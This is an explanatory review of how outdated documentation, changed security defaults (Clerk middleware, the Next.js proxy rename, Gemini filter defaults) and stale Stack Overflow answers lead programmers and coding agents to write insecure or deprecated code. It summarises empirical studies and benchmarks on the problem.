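The main reason is that middleware can give programmers a false sense of security. Its rules describe web addresses, but the code behind those addresses is what needs protection, and the rules can fail to cover it. A programmer can make a mistake in a pattern, or Clerk and Next.js can interpret the same address differently, as happened in a flaw that GitLab's *GHSA-vqx2-fgx2-5wq9* (2026) dates to April 16. That flaw affected only the decision to let a request through, and did not allow anyone to take over another user's session. Clerk also cites several flaws disclosed in 2025 in the frameworks' own middleware. A check inside the page still runs even if the middleware misses a request.

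Older text about `createRouteMatcher()` is still usable because the function behaves as before, but Clerk plans to remove it in the next major version. Until then, the function prints one warning to the console during development. An agent that starts the development server and reads all of its output could see this warning, but one that only edits files would not.

The migration itself can expose pages. A project that protects everything outside a short public list has to add a check to each protected page before it deletes the middleware rule. Clerk warns that forgetting one "silently makes it public". Putting the check only in a layout, the frame that several pages share, isn't enough, because Next.js doesn't always run the layout again when a visitor moves to another page.

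Once a project has finished migrating, its middleware file contains the bare line `export default clerkMiddleware()`. The same line is a serious mistake in a project that relies on middleware for protection, so a reviewer can no longer tell from this file whether the site is protected and has to check the pages.

After the migration, a project note such as "New pages need no login check of their own" is also wrong. If that line stays in an instruction file, an agent that follows it will leave the next page it creates open to everyone. The new page's code won't produce a warning, but a lint rule from Clerk can flag the missing check if the project has enabled it.

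Clerk recommends testing each migrated part of the site while signed out. This test can mislead if the project keeps a redirect in its middleware, which Clerk allows to send signed-out visitors to the login page sooner. The redirect will send the test request to the login page even if the requested page has no authentication check of its own. Clerk therefore suggests authentication tests that skip the redirect.

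Clerk's pages don't all reflect the latest advice. The reference page for `clerkMiddleware()` is recent enough to include instructions for Next.js 16, but it recommends `createRouteMatcher()` with no deprecation notice. The page is undated, and this version may be older than the deprecation. An agent that retrieved it would also have trouble telling whether the advice was current.

### Next.js renames the middleware file

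Next.js 16, released in October 2025, also renamed the file that holds these checks from `middleware.ts` to `proxy.ts`. Many tutorials still use the old name, and some blog posts claim that Next.js 16 silently ignores a file with that name. If so, upgrading would disable every check in the file.

Next.js's documentation contradicts the claim that version 16 ignores the old `middleware` file. The release announcement described the file as deprecated but still available for projects that use the Edge runtime, a restricted environment for running code close to the visitor (Next.js, 2025). *How to upgrade to version 16*, updated in November 2026, still advises those projects to keep using `middleware` because the new file doesn't support Edge.

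Next.js also warns about the old name, and *Renaming Middleware to Proxy* is the help page for that warning. The warning appears in a log that a developer, ainuRakk, posted in *Convex Auth with nextjs 16*. ainuRakk had followed the documentation of Convex, a database service, and ended up with a middleware file in a Next.js 16 project. The server printed the deprecation warning and then a message that it was ready, so the old name did not stop it from starting. An error about request headers followed. ainuRakk suspected the middleware file, and OpenAI's Codex had suggested a compatibility problem, but the cause is not clear from the log.

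The evidence best supports the conclusion that a `middleware.ts` file still runs in Next.js 16 and produces a warning. These sources don't include a test of upgrading a project and then requesting a protected page while signed out, so a team that depends on such a file should run that test itself.

The renaming does not change what the checks do. Next.js' *Deprecate `middleware` and recommend `proxy`*, the note attached to the code change, presents the new file as a direct replacement in which only the exported function needs a new name. Clerk's users don't need to rename the function, because Clerk's code exports it without relying on a name. According to Next.js' *proxy.js*, the new file always runs on Node.js, the ordinary server environment, and Next.js raises an error if the file still contains a setting that selects a runtime.

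A more dangerous mismatch can occur when an agent applies new documentation to an old project. Clerk's current example puts the code in `proxy.ts`, with a note that projects on Next.js 15 or earlier must use `middleware.ts`, the name used in the Next.js 15 documentation. If an agent misses the note and creates `proxy.ts` in a version 15 project, Next.js will probably treat it as an ordinary file and never run it. Pages that call Clerk directly may fail with an error, because Clerk needs its middleware to work. Pages that relied on the file as their only check would be open to everyone.

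In this example the documentation is current but the project is old, so the agent needs documentation that matches the project's version. Next.js now offers this to coding agents.

Next.js plans to drop the old file name in a future version. In projects that still use it, that version could either stop with an error or ignore the file. If it ignores the file, the blog posts' warning will become accurate.

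Like Clerk, Next.js now discourages programmers from relying on `proxy.ts` for security. Its reference page describes the feature as a last resort and recommends a check inside each Server Function, a piece of server code that a page can call directly. Moving such a function to another page, or changing the matcher, can remove the file's protection without any error. However, the same page also lists authentication among the tasks the file is particularly useful for. An agent that retrieved only that passage could conclude that a check in `proxy.ts` was enough.

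### The default content filter in the Gemini API

Clerk's users at least get a new version number as a warning. With a hosted service, the provider can change a default without the developer installing anything new.

Google's Gemini API lets programs send prompts to Google's language models. It includes adjustable filters for harmful content, and a developer can set how readily each one blocks a prompt or a reply. Stored copies of Google's documentation show how the default has moved:

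| Year of the copy | Default |
|---|---|
| 2024 | "Block some" |
| 2025 | "Block none" for newer stable models |
| 2026 | "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later |

A developer who built a homework helper for children in 2024 could have read that the filter blocks some content by default and left the setting out, so the code would contain no trace of that decision. If an agent later replaced the model's name with a newer model's, requests would still work, but the adjustable filter would be off. Ordinary questions about fractions would not reveal the problem.

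The 2024 text may still be correct for some programs, because the default depends on the model. An accurate description therefore has to name both the model and the setting. Developers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold explicitly in their code, so that it does not depend on the default and reviewers can see it.

Even when the adjustable filters are set to "Off", Google keeps built-in protections that developers cannot disable, including protection against content that endangers children. An outdated belief about the default therefore affects only the adjustable filters, though those could matter a great deal for a children's app.

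### An agent's own permission settings

Coding agents have safeguards of their own. The harness may require approval before it runs certain commands, or confine the agent to certain folders. People configure these limits in settings files, often by copying from a guide or a colleague, so the copied settings can be out of date in the same way as a tutorial about Clerk.

When a vendor renames a setting, the harness can reject the old name, accept it with a warning, or ignore it. Ignoring it is worst for a rule that forbids something, because the user thinks a limit is in place when the harness no longer applies it. If the harness ignores an old rule that allows something, the user will probably just see an extra approval request.

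The histories of Clerk, Next.js and Gemini don't establish how Claude Code, Codex CLI, VS Code or Cursor handle their old settings, which may vary even between settings in the same product. A user would need to check each rule against the vendor's current settings reference and changelog. Testing a copied rule in a disposable project is also worthwhile. The user can ask the agent to do something harmless that the rule should block, then confirm that the harness blocks it.

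## Outdated and insecure answers on Stack Overflow

When a safeguard changes, the vendor can update its own manual, but nobody is responsible for updating the advice that programmers give each other. Much of this advice is on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that held 15 million questions and 23 million answers by September 2017. Studies of the site cover the second step of the path, in which old text stays in circulation, and some also trace that text into code that people wrote. Most of their data dates from 2020 or earlier, and none tested a model or a coding agent.

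### How the site ranks and preserves answers

A question on Stack Overflow can have many answers. The person who asked can mark one as accepted, and readers can vote and comment on each answer. By default, the site sorts answers by score, which reflects those votes (Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software*). The site displays only the newest version of an answer and keeps all earlier versions in a history.

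Stack Overflow answers keep their votes and accepted status after they become outdated. Suppose someone asked in 2023 how to keep signed-out visitors away from the pages of a Clerk project. A reasonable answer then was to call `authMiddleware()`, which protected every page by default, so the asker accepted it and other readers voted for it. Clerk's newer function protects no pages by default, but the asker has a working site and little reason to come back. A correct answer written today would start with no votes, below the old one.

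A reader who notices that an answer is outdated or insecure can edit it, write a new one or leave a comment. Only an edit changes the code that later visitors copy from the old answer.

### How often people correct obsolete answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked for answers that readers had reported as obsolete. They searched an August 2017 copy of the site's data for answers with a comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They dropped an answer if the same word appeared in the question or in any of its answers, since the whole discussion might then be about an obsolete technology. This left 52,177 answers. They checked 669 by hand and found that 167 were not obsolete, so the method is about 75% accurate. In one false alarm, the commenter only meant that the result of a function call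 would go out of date immediately.

In 58.4% of cases, the comment pointing out that an answer was obsolete appeared within 24 hours of the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when posted. In one example, someone recommended the C# class `SoapFormatter`, and three minutes later another user pointed out that it was obsolete and named a replacement. Outdated advice therefore appears in new answers as well as old ones, because some people write from outdated knowledge.

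The 58.4% figure probably overstates how common this is. It is a share of the answers that somebody reported, and an answer is likely to get most of its scrutiny when it is new. An answer that went out of date five years later without anyone commenting isn't in the data. The figure also includes false alarms, which the researchers removed only from the smaller sample they read by hand.

The researchers expanded that sample to 669 answers that really were obsolete, to see how users responded. Users had updated the answer in 20.5% of cases and added a new one in 6.3%, taking 118 days on average. In the full data, 44.1% of the reported answers were accepted, but the researchers found no asker who had accepted a different answer after the comment. A comment contained the solution in 44.8% of the sampled cases, so the right information is often on the page but outside the code that a visitor would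 copy.

The tags with the highest share of answers reported as obsolete were Node.js (0.36% of all answers with that tag), Ajax (0.34%), Android (0.32%) and Objective-C (0.32%). All four are used to build websites or mobile apps, where new versions arrive quickly. The shares are small because an obsolete answer counts only if someone left a comment containing one of the four search terms, so they are more useful for comparing topics than for estimating how many answers are obsolete. Popular tags had neither higher nor lower shares than small ones. In the sample, the most common causes of obsolescence were changes to libraries (31.7%) and to programming languages (30.9%).

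Without relying on comments, Zhang and colleagues found 10,793 answers that mentioned an internet standards document that had since been replaced by a newer one. Users had updated only 611 of these answers, or 5.7%.

### Always insecure, newly insecure or merely unusable

None of those figures measures security. An obsolete answer can be harmless, and answers can be insecure even when they are up to date. It helps to separate three faults because they have different remedies.

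Some answers were insecure from the start. A common example is code that makes an Android app accept any server's certificate, the file that proves a server's identity. The code gets rid of an error message but exposes the app's traffic to impostors. Documentation for the right version doesn't make this code safe, because it is insecure in every version.

People can take years to notice that an answer is insecure. Jallow and colleagues describe an answer from 2009 whose code for handling XML could let an attacker read confidential files. A commenter pointed out the weakness almost ten years after the last edit to the code, and the answer was fixed in March 2021. Someone who saw only the edit history might think the code had become insecure around then, when people had only just noticed the weakness.

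Other answers were sound when written but became insecure when the software changed or experts raised their standards. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) set out rules for labelling code as secure or insecure, and some of those rules are now outdated. It classed version 1.1 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, as secure, but the protocol's standards body deprecated that version in 2021. It also accepted 1,000 rounds of computation for turning a password into an encryption key, far fewer than security guides recommend today. The Clerk answer above also becomes insecure if a reader applies its assumption to the new function. Code with any of these faults may run without an error or warning.

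An answer can also simply stop working, for example because it calls a function that no longer exists. That failure is easy to notice, so it mostly wastes time, unless the fix introduces a weaker default, as it can with Clerk.

Zhang and colleagues divide obsolete answers differently. They call an answer "legacy" if it still works but is no longer the recommended approach, and "invalid" if it no longer works. In their sample, 63.8% were legacy. This division is of little use for judging security, because a legacy answer may be the right one for a project on an older version, or it may be dangerous.

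### What people build from each source

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment they had presented a year earlier in *You Get Where You're Looking For*. They asked 54 people, mostly students, to add four features to an Android app, with 20 to 30 minutes for each feature. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow, and a third only two books, while the fourth could use anything they liked.

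Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution, and the general instructions did not mention security. In one task, the app had to connect to a server whose certificate had the wrong name. Participants could do this securely by writing an exception for that one case, or insecurely by making the app accept every certificate.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
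|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (85.7%) | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73.0%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (65.5%) | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51.4%) | 17 |

In this experiment, the group that had only Stack Overflow and the group that had only the official documentation were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 solutions that worked but were insecure. Most failures in the documentation group were people who had no working solution, which they could see. The group with books did best, with 27 solutions that worked and were secure. These results differ slightly from the usual summary of the experiment, which is that Stack Overflow makes code work and the official documentation makes it secure.

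The researchers had confirmed in advance that every source contained a secure solution to each task, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. But on Stack Overflow, an insecure solution was often easier to find than a secure one. Participants opened 41 relevant discussions there, and 20 of them contained ready-to-copy code. In 10 of those 20, all of the code was insecure, and only 3 of those 10 discussed the security consequences.

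Some participants knowingly used bad code. One called a piece of code a very bad idea and then used it anyway. Everyone in the free-choice group visited the official documentation, but as time ran out they often pasted code from Stack Overflow, and their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. Across all groups, only four people included "secure" or "security" in a search.

The experiment is better evidence about answers that were insecure from the start, such as advice to accept every certificate, and about how people choose when they are short of time. It does not show that old answers caused the insecure code.

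Votes might help readers avoid such answers. Among the discussions that participants opened, those with secure code had a median of 145 votes and those with insecure code had a median of 14, but there were so few discussions that the difference could be due to chance.

### How much insecure code reached Android apps

Fischer and colleagues measured how far such code had spread beyond the site. They worked in five steps.

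1. They collected the code snippets from all Android posts on Stack Overflow, using data from March 2016.
2. They kept the 4,019 snippets that used a security library.
3. Reviewers inspected 1,360 snippets and labelled them secure or insecure, and the researchers trained a classifier on these labels to sort the rest. This gave 1,161 insecure snippets.
4. They converted each snippet into a graph of how its parts depend on each other, which can be compared with other code more reliably than the raw text.
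5. They searched for the same patterns in 1.3 million apps from Google Play, the Android app store.

Security-related code from Stack Overflow appeared in 15.4% of the apps studied, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. So about 15% of all the apps studied, or nearly 200,000, contained insecure code that matched a question or an answer on the site.

An app counted toward the 97.9% if it matched even one insecure snippet, so the figure can be much higher than the share of security-related snippets on the site that were insecure, which was 29%. A match also doesn't prove that the app's developer copied the code from Stack Overflow, since the developer and the person who posted it may have taken it from the same tutorial. On the other hand, the reviewers were lenient and counted code as secure if it broke with good practice but was not easy to exploit.

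The study also can't distinguish code that was always insecure from code that became insecure, because the reviewers judged every snippet, regardless of age, by the standards at the time of the review.

### Projects that keep the old copy

When someone corrects an answer, the correction does not reach the programs that already contain the old code. Jallow and colleagues measured how often this happens in open-source software by comparing 1.5 million snippets, each of which had changed at least once on Stack Overflow, with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. The snippets were at least ten lines long and written in Java, C, Python or JavaScript.

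Several snippets often matched the same piece of code, so the researchers used a series of rules to pick the most likely source. For example, they discarded any snippet newer than the project's copy and preferred those with more votes. They tested the rules on 315 pieces of code whose developers had named the answer they used, and the rules identified the right answer in 304 cases.

The researchers found an outdated version of a snippet in 2,109 projects, almost one in five of all the projects and 75% of those with any matching code. They found no case in the projects' histories of developers updating their copy to a newer version from the site.

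Most of these missed edits were unrelated to security. The researchers searched comments and edit notes for relevant words, read the results, and confirmed 26 posts whose fixes were missing from 43 projects. In 38 of the projects, the missing fix was for a recognised security weakness, while the other five lacked only ordinary bug fixes. The XML code from 2009 was one of the security cases, and its vulnerable version had been in Lucene-Solr, a widely used search program, since January 2012.

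The 43 affected projects are only about 0.4% of the 11,479. This is probably an underestimate, because the method finds a weakness only if someone on Stack Overflow mentioned it in a comment or an edit note. Other developers had also copied each of these projects an average of 1,085 times, and the copies may contain the same fault.

The timing of the warnings shows how hard it would be for a developer to keep up with them by hand. In 17 of 29 cases, the warning appeared after the developer had copied the code, almost three years later on average. In the other 12 cases, the warning had already been on the page for an average of 495 days when the developer added the code. Linking to the answer did not solve the problem either, since 13 of the 43 projects had done so in their code.

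Telling the maintainers worked much better. The researchers reported the problems to all 43 projects, and 33 fixed the code. This suggests that the developers didn't know a better version existed, not that they had chosen to keep the old one.

### Which findings held up on newer data

Answers on Stack Overflow keep changing, so a percentage from 2016 may not describe the site today. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of insecure or faulty code on the site and repeated six of them with data from 2022 or 2023. Four of the six gave significantly different results. One of those four was mainly about JavaScript style, and the table gives a central result from each of the other three.

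| Measurement | Original result | Result on newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Python questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| C and C++ snippets with weaknesses that improved after three or more edits | 41.8% | 7.4% |
| Precision of DICOS, a tool that finds insecure snippets from their edits | 91% | 11% |

These differences don't all come from changes on the site. For C and C++, Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the weakness scanner and had to leave out one of the original filters because it was no longer available. Even on the old data, the published DICOS code flagged 26,550 posts as insecure, while the original study had reported 12,458.

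The Python comparison is more reliable because Jallow and Bugiel reproduced the original numbers by running the original code on the old data. But fewer than half as many snippets met the study's conditions in the newer data, even though there were more questions. Some of the apparent improvement may come from this change in the sample.

One finding about Python did hold, which was that users with a high reputation on the site were about as likely to post insecure code as those with a low one. Whether an answer was accepted may not be a useful guide to its security either. In the original study, DICOS flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others. In the newer data, it flagged 7.72% and 6.61%, but these figures are weak evidence because many of the tool's alarms were false.

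Fischer and colleagues' results on cryptography changed least, both in the 2017 study and in a follow-up from the same group. Jallow and Bugiel couldn't rerun the classifier because it had not been released, so they checked whether people had edited the snippets it had labelled. They traced 2,370 of the snippets from 2016, of which 687 were insecure. By September 2023, people had fixed nine of the insecure ones. Of the 16,343 snippets in the follow-up, only eight would have received a different label five years later.

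"Stable" here means that people rarely corrected the insecure answers. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users have the expertise to notice and fix such mistakes. The overall share of insecure cryptography code on the site may have changed, but nobody has classified the newer snippets.

Readers raise security problems much more often than anyone visibly fixes them. In the newer data, about 3.1 million posts had a comment that an automatic classifier judged relevant to security, but only 98,139 of those posts also had an edit note that mentioned security. Both numbers are rough because the classifier produces many false positives and most edits have no note.

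Jallow and Bugiel did not repeat any experiments with human participants, so the results of Acar and colleagues have had no such test.

### What carries over to models and agents

These studies describe text and code that a model may have been trained on, but they don't show what it learned. Models do produce deprecated calls and misuse security APIs, though this doesn't prove that the errors came from Stack Overflow.

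Correcting an answer doesn't change a model that has already trained on the old version. A model trained later may take in the corrected answer along with uncorrected copies in public projects. Jallow and colleagues found the most widely reused outdated snippet in 7,088 files. A model would plausibly reproduce the version that appears most often in its training data, but none of these studies tested this.

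A coding agent may also miss comments warning that an answer's code is unsafe, which a person can read on the page. A model trained on the answers without the comments, or on copies of the code in GitHub projects, receives the code without the warning. The same can happen during retrieval if the search tool returns only the accepted answer.

According to Jallow and Bugiel, the number of new Java and JavaScript snippets on Stack Overflow peaked between 2013 and 2018 and has fallen since. Much of the site's material on those languages therefore describes software from that period.

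The behaviour of the people in these studies is less likely to carry over to coding agents. Acar's participants pasted insecure code when they ran short of time and couldn't work out how to apply the official documentation. A coding agent can read a long manual in seconds and open the installed library's source code, so it doesn't face the same choice between a quick answer and a safe one. But like them, it may use insecure code when a task doesn't mention security, because the insecure solution works and nothing prompts a search for a better one.

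Jallow and colleagues identified answers that people corrected on a known date, along with the code before and after each correction. A researcher could use this data to test a model directly, by giving it the original questions and counting how often it produces the uncorrected code. For answers that were always insecure, the test would also show whether a warning posted years later affects what the model writes.

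## How old API knowledge gets into generated code

A coding agent can write outdated code because its model remembers an old version of a library or because the text in its context describes one. It can also write the old call even when given the current documentation. Research on this covers the third and fourth steps of the path, in which an agent takes in old text and acts on it. Most experiments gave a model a single prompt and no tools, but two studies observed which documents agents open and which library versions they choose.

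### Many versions in one model

Models learn to call a library mostly from public code, and old public code stays online. PyTorch, a machine learning library, has replaced its least-squares function twice, from `torch.gels()` to `torch.lstsq()` in 2019 and then to `torch.linalg.lstsq()` in 2021. Code using each of the three names is still available as training data. A new name starts with no examples, while the old ones have years of them. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, point out that training compresses this mixture into a single set of weights, with no explicit mechanism for separating the versions.

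*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early study measuring how old API knowledge affects generated code, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

1. They collected 145 pairs of a deprecated call and its replacement from eight Python libraries.
2. They searched public code for functions that used either call, and found 9,022 with the deprecated one and 19,103 with the replacement.
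3. They cut off each function just before the call and gave the beginning to seven models, including CodeLlama and GPT-3.5.
4. They checked whether the model's next line contained the deprecated call, the replacement or something else.

When a model wrote either the deprecated call or its replacement, it chose the deprecated one between 24.9% (the smallest model) and 37.4% (GPT-3.5) of the time. The models used the deprecated call in 70% to 90% of cases where the original programmer had used it, but in only 9% to 18% of cases where the programmer had used the replacement. The models were not shown the programmer's call, so they were responding to other features of the code, such as variable names and neighboring calls. Some models may also have seen the same functions during training, since the code was public.

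An agent that adds a page to an old project is in a similar position, because the files it reads first are full of old patterns. Following them may be right if the project still uses the old version. Wang and colleagues counted the deprecated call as wrong in every case.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) quotes 37.4% as the share of all GPT-3.5's API calls that were deprecated, but the figure covers only the 13.2% of completions in which the model wrote either the deprecated call or its replacement. Deprecated calls therefore appeared in about 5% of all its completions.

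The rate also varied by library. It was below 20% for NumPy but 50% to 70% for PyTorch, which had moved many functions to a new package without changing how programmers use them. When the old and new calls fit into the same code, little in the context indicates which one to use. Clerk's `authMiddleware()` and `clerkMiddleware()` present a similar problem because they go in the same place in the same file.

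Wang and colleagues also tried a simple repair. Whenever a model wrote a deprecated call, their program substituted the replacement and let the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls from the models they could run themselves. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) instead describes a training method that discourages deprecated calls and encourages their replacements.

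Both methods assume the replacement does the same job as the old call, which is not true of Clerk's two functions. A model that could no longer produce the old call would also be less useful to a team that still runs the old version.

### What newer models do when a version is specified

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write code for a particular version of a Python library. Each of its 328 problems specifies a version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version. One problem asks for a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini used the setting `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and its code failed the test.

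The strongest models of the time solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Most of the library versions dated from 2021 to 2023, so the models had probably seen code for them and had trouble choosing the right version. Searching the libraries' documentation raised the best score to 59.4%, for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Error messages helped more. When Misra and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini the error from a short visible test and let it try again, its score on the hidden tests rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. Every model improved more on the visible test than on the hidden tests, so the models were better at fixing the fault they were shown than at finding others.

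Cipollone and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared unchanged functions with those that developers had added, removed or modified. Accuracy on the unchanged functions was about the same for every version, but accuracy on the rest fell toward the newest versions. Even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on these than on the unchanged functions. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap, so newer models are improving.

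Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to training on mixed versions. They also checked whether the newest versions had appeared too close to the end of the models' training data, and found that this did not account for the decline.

Specifying which version to use made no measurable difference. Adding documentation to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but the documentation described the required function without naming it, so some of the gain probably came from explaining what the code should do. That wouldn't help an agent that already has a clear task but has wrong information about a default.

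These models had no tools and no time to reason. An agent can consult documentation, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that it does so only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. If an old call still runs in the new version, the agent has no sign that it should check. They didn't test this on agents, but it describes the danger of a changed security default well.

### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

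Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes that eight Python libraries had made after December 2023. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before then, and put information about the changes in the prompt. The changes were 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. SciPy alone accounted for 118 of them.

The study tested CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, small versions of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini, all of which were old when it appeared in April 2026. Ashik and colleagues chose them because testing outdated knowledge requires models that haven't learned about the API changes. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, which may follow supplied text much more reliably.

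Each prompt asked for a short program that used the changed function. One form gave only a notice of the change, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. The other form added the function's full documentation. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each program had at least attempted to follow the change, then ran those programs with the new version of the library.

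| Information in the prompt | Programs that attempted the change | Share of those that ran | Share of all programs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Notice and full documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |

The last column comes from adding up the study's counts over all 2,970 programs in each condition. Its figures are lower than the often-quoted 42.55% and 66.36%, which leave out programs that ignored the change.

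Some of these failures may occur because a short notice about a new function doesn't explain how to call it, so the model has to guess, rather than because the model relied on old knowledge. Documentation both supplies that information and contradicts old knowledge, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Documentation could also make results worse. For modified functions, the share of CodeLlama-13B's programs that ran fell from 41.90% to 14.29% when the prompt included documentation.

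In a further condition, the models were asked to reason about the documentation before writing the program, then compare the program with the documentation and correct it. This raised the share of all programs that attempted the change and ran from 58% to 67%, mostly because of the check afterwards. The study reports a gain of 11.33%, which is the relative increase in the share of attempts that ran and equals about seven and a half percentage points.

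Even with this help, 195 programs did not follow the change at all. Of these, 82 ignored it, 32 used only the old function and 24 mixed old and new. When a library had modified a function, a common mistake was to call the right function but ignore its changed parameters. This is worrying because programmers often configure safeguards through such parameters.

Another 781 programs attempted the change but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, while 47.9% were unrelated to the change, mostly syntax errors and similar mistakes. A more capable model would avoid many of those unrelated errors even if it handled outdated knowledge no better.

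### Models follow the code example

Documentation usually combines explanations with sample code, and models rely heavily on the samples. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models retrieved documentation for less common Python libraries, which raised the average share of tasks solved by 83% to 220%, depending on the library. When the researchers removed one part of the documentation at a time, losing the code examples lowered performance by far the most, while losing the descriptions made little difference.

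Copying suited these tasks because each one came from an example in the documentation. In a separate test, the researchers supplied an example that did not match the task. Four of the five models did better when they received the same page without the example. When the example was included, they often missed the difference and copied a pattern that did not fit.

The researchers also put slightly wrong function names into either the example or the surrounding text. Wrong names in the example did more harm, which suggests that the models tended to follow the code when the two disagreed slightly.

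If current models behave like those Chen and colleagues tested, the unprotected setup example on Clerk's reference page could mislead an agent even when it has retrieved the right page for the right version.

### A program that runs can still be unsafe

These experiments mostly count crashes and other obvious failures, or calls to the wrong function, and none measures security faults that raise no error. Ashik and colleagues counted a program as correct if it attempted the change and ran without an error, so a program that ran with a safeguard turned off would have passed. Misra and colleagues' hidden tests are stricter, but they check whether the code does what the task required. Cipollone and colleagues compared the function and parameters the model chose with the expected ones.

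Ashik and colleagues describe a failure that shows how an old call can go unnoticed. They asked GPT-4o mini to use `numpy.unique_values`, a new function that finds the distinct values in a list. The model instead called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. The program did not follow the request, but it would still run.

The old function was harmless in that program, but a model could score higher on all of these tests and still write code that relies on `clerkMiddleware()` to protect every page.

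### Which documentation agents open

An agent working in a repository can correct its model's outdated knowledge by reading, so what it reads matters. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 coding sessions shared by developers, 380 of them with Claude Code. The study found 3,033 occasions when an agent searched for, read, edited or created documentation.

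Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these interactions, and the agents' own working notes, such as plans and logs, for 25.1%. API references accounted for only 1.3%. Among searches and reads alone, the shares were 33.7% for instruction files, 23.7% for working notes and 2.3% for API references.

Agents may look up APIs more often than these figures suggest, because Gao and Chen could see only files in the repository, and API references are usually on a website. The count also excludes comments inside the code. The figures understate how often agents receive instruction files, because the harness loads these automatically at the start of a session. The share for working notes is uncertain, since a language model assigned many of the labels and nobody checked them by hand.

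Among the documents stored with the code, agents mostly use the ones that people or other agents wrote for them. An outdated line about a login check in an instruction file is likely to reach many more sessions than the same line in the project's API reference. Working notes can also become outdated. An agent may record that the middleware protects every page, and another agent may read the note after the middleware has changed. Gao and Chen did not measure how many notes were out of date.

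Agents seldom turned to the documentation, even after an explicit failure. After a failed test, build or command, they first read a document in 109 of 2,034 cases (5.4%), read code in 631 and simply tried again in 404. Reading code can be the better choice, especially if that code includes the installed library, but retrying the same command provides no new information about the API.

Agents were also less likely to run tests shortly after consulting a document. They ran tests within the next three recorded actions in 0.5% of cases, compared with 2.2% at other points in the sessions. This is weak evidence that agents accept what they read without checking it, because they may have run tests later and the data doesn't include their private reasoning.

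### Agents also remember old version numbers

When a coding agent adds a library to a project, it often chooses the version itself. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) points out that most research leaves out this choice by specifying the version in advance.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 small tasks to two agents. One was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and the other was a different harness, OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A typical task asked for a new Python project for heavy numerical computation, without mentioning any library. Each agent attempted every task three times. The researchers left out attempts in which the agent did not add the expected library, and called a version stale if the project's settings excluded the latest release.

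Claude Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%), and DeepSeek did so in 54 of 139 (39%). The results depended strongly on the packaging system.

| Packaging system | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
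| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for a project, like its tests, and has no install command that looks up the newest version. Both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the stale share falls to 10% for Opus (12 of 116) and 22% for DeepSeek (24 of 109).

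In Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release, so their memory of version numbers didn't matter. With Maven, where a habit of looking things up can help, Opus checked the online package registry in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in 14.

A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and these figures don't count known vulnerabilities. The agents also chose some old versions deliberately. Both usually picked an old release of Kotlin for a project that had to work with Java 7, which newer releases no longer supported.

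YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, checks versions with a hook, a program that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point.

1. The agent tries to save a file that lists the project's libraries, or to run an install command that specifies a version.
2. Before this happens, the hook looks up each library in the package registry.
3. If a version is stale or the library doesn't exist, the hook blocks the action and returns a message. For a stale version, the message includes the current one, for example "numpy 1.26.4 → 2.5.4".
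4. The agent tries again, and the hook repeats the check.

With the hook in place, the agents corrected 39 of 42 stale Opus runs and 52 of 54 stale DeepSeek runs. Two of the three uncorrected Opus runs used an unusual file layout that YUL could not read.

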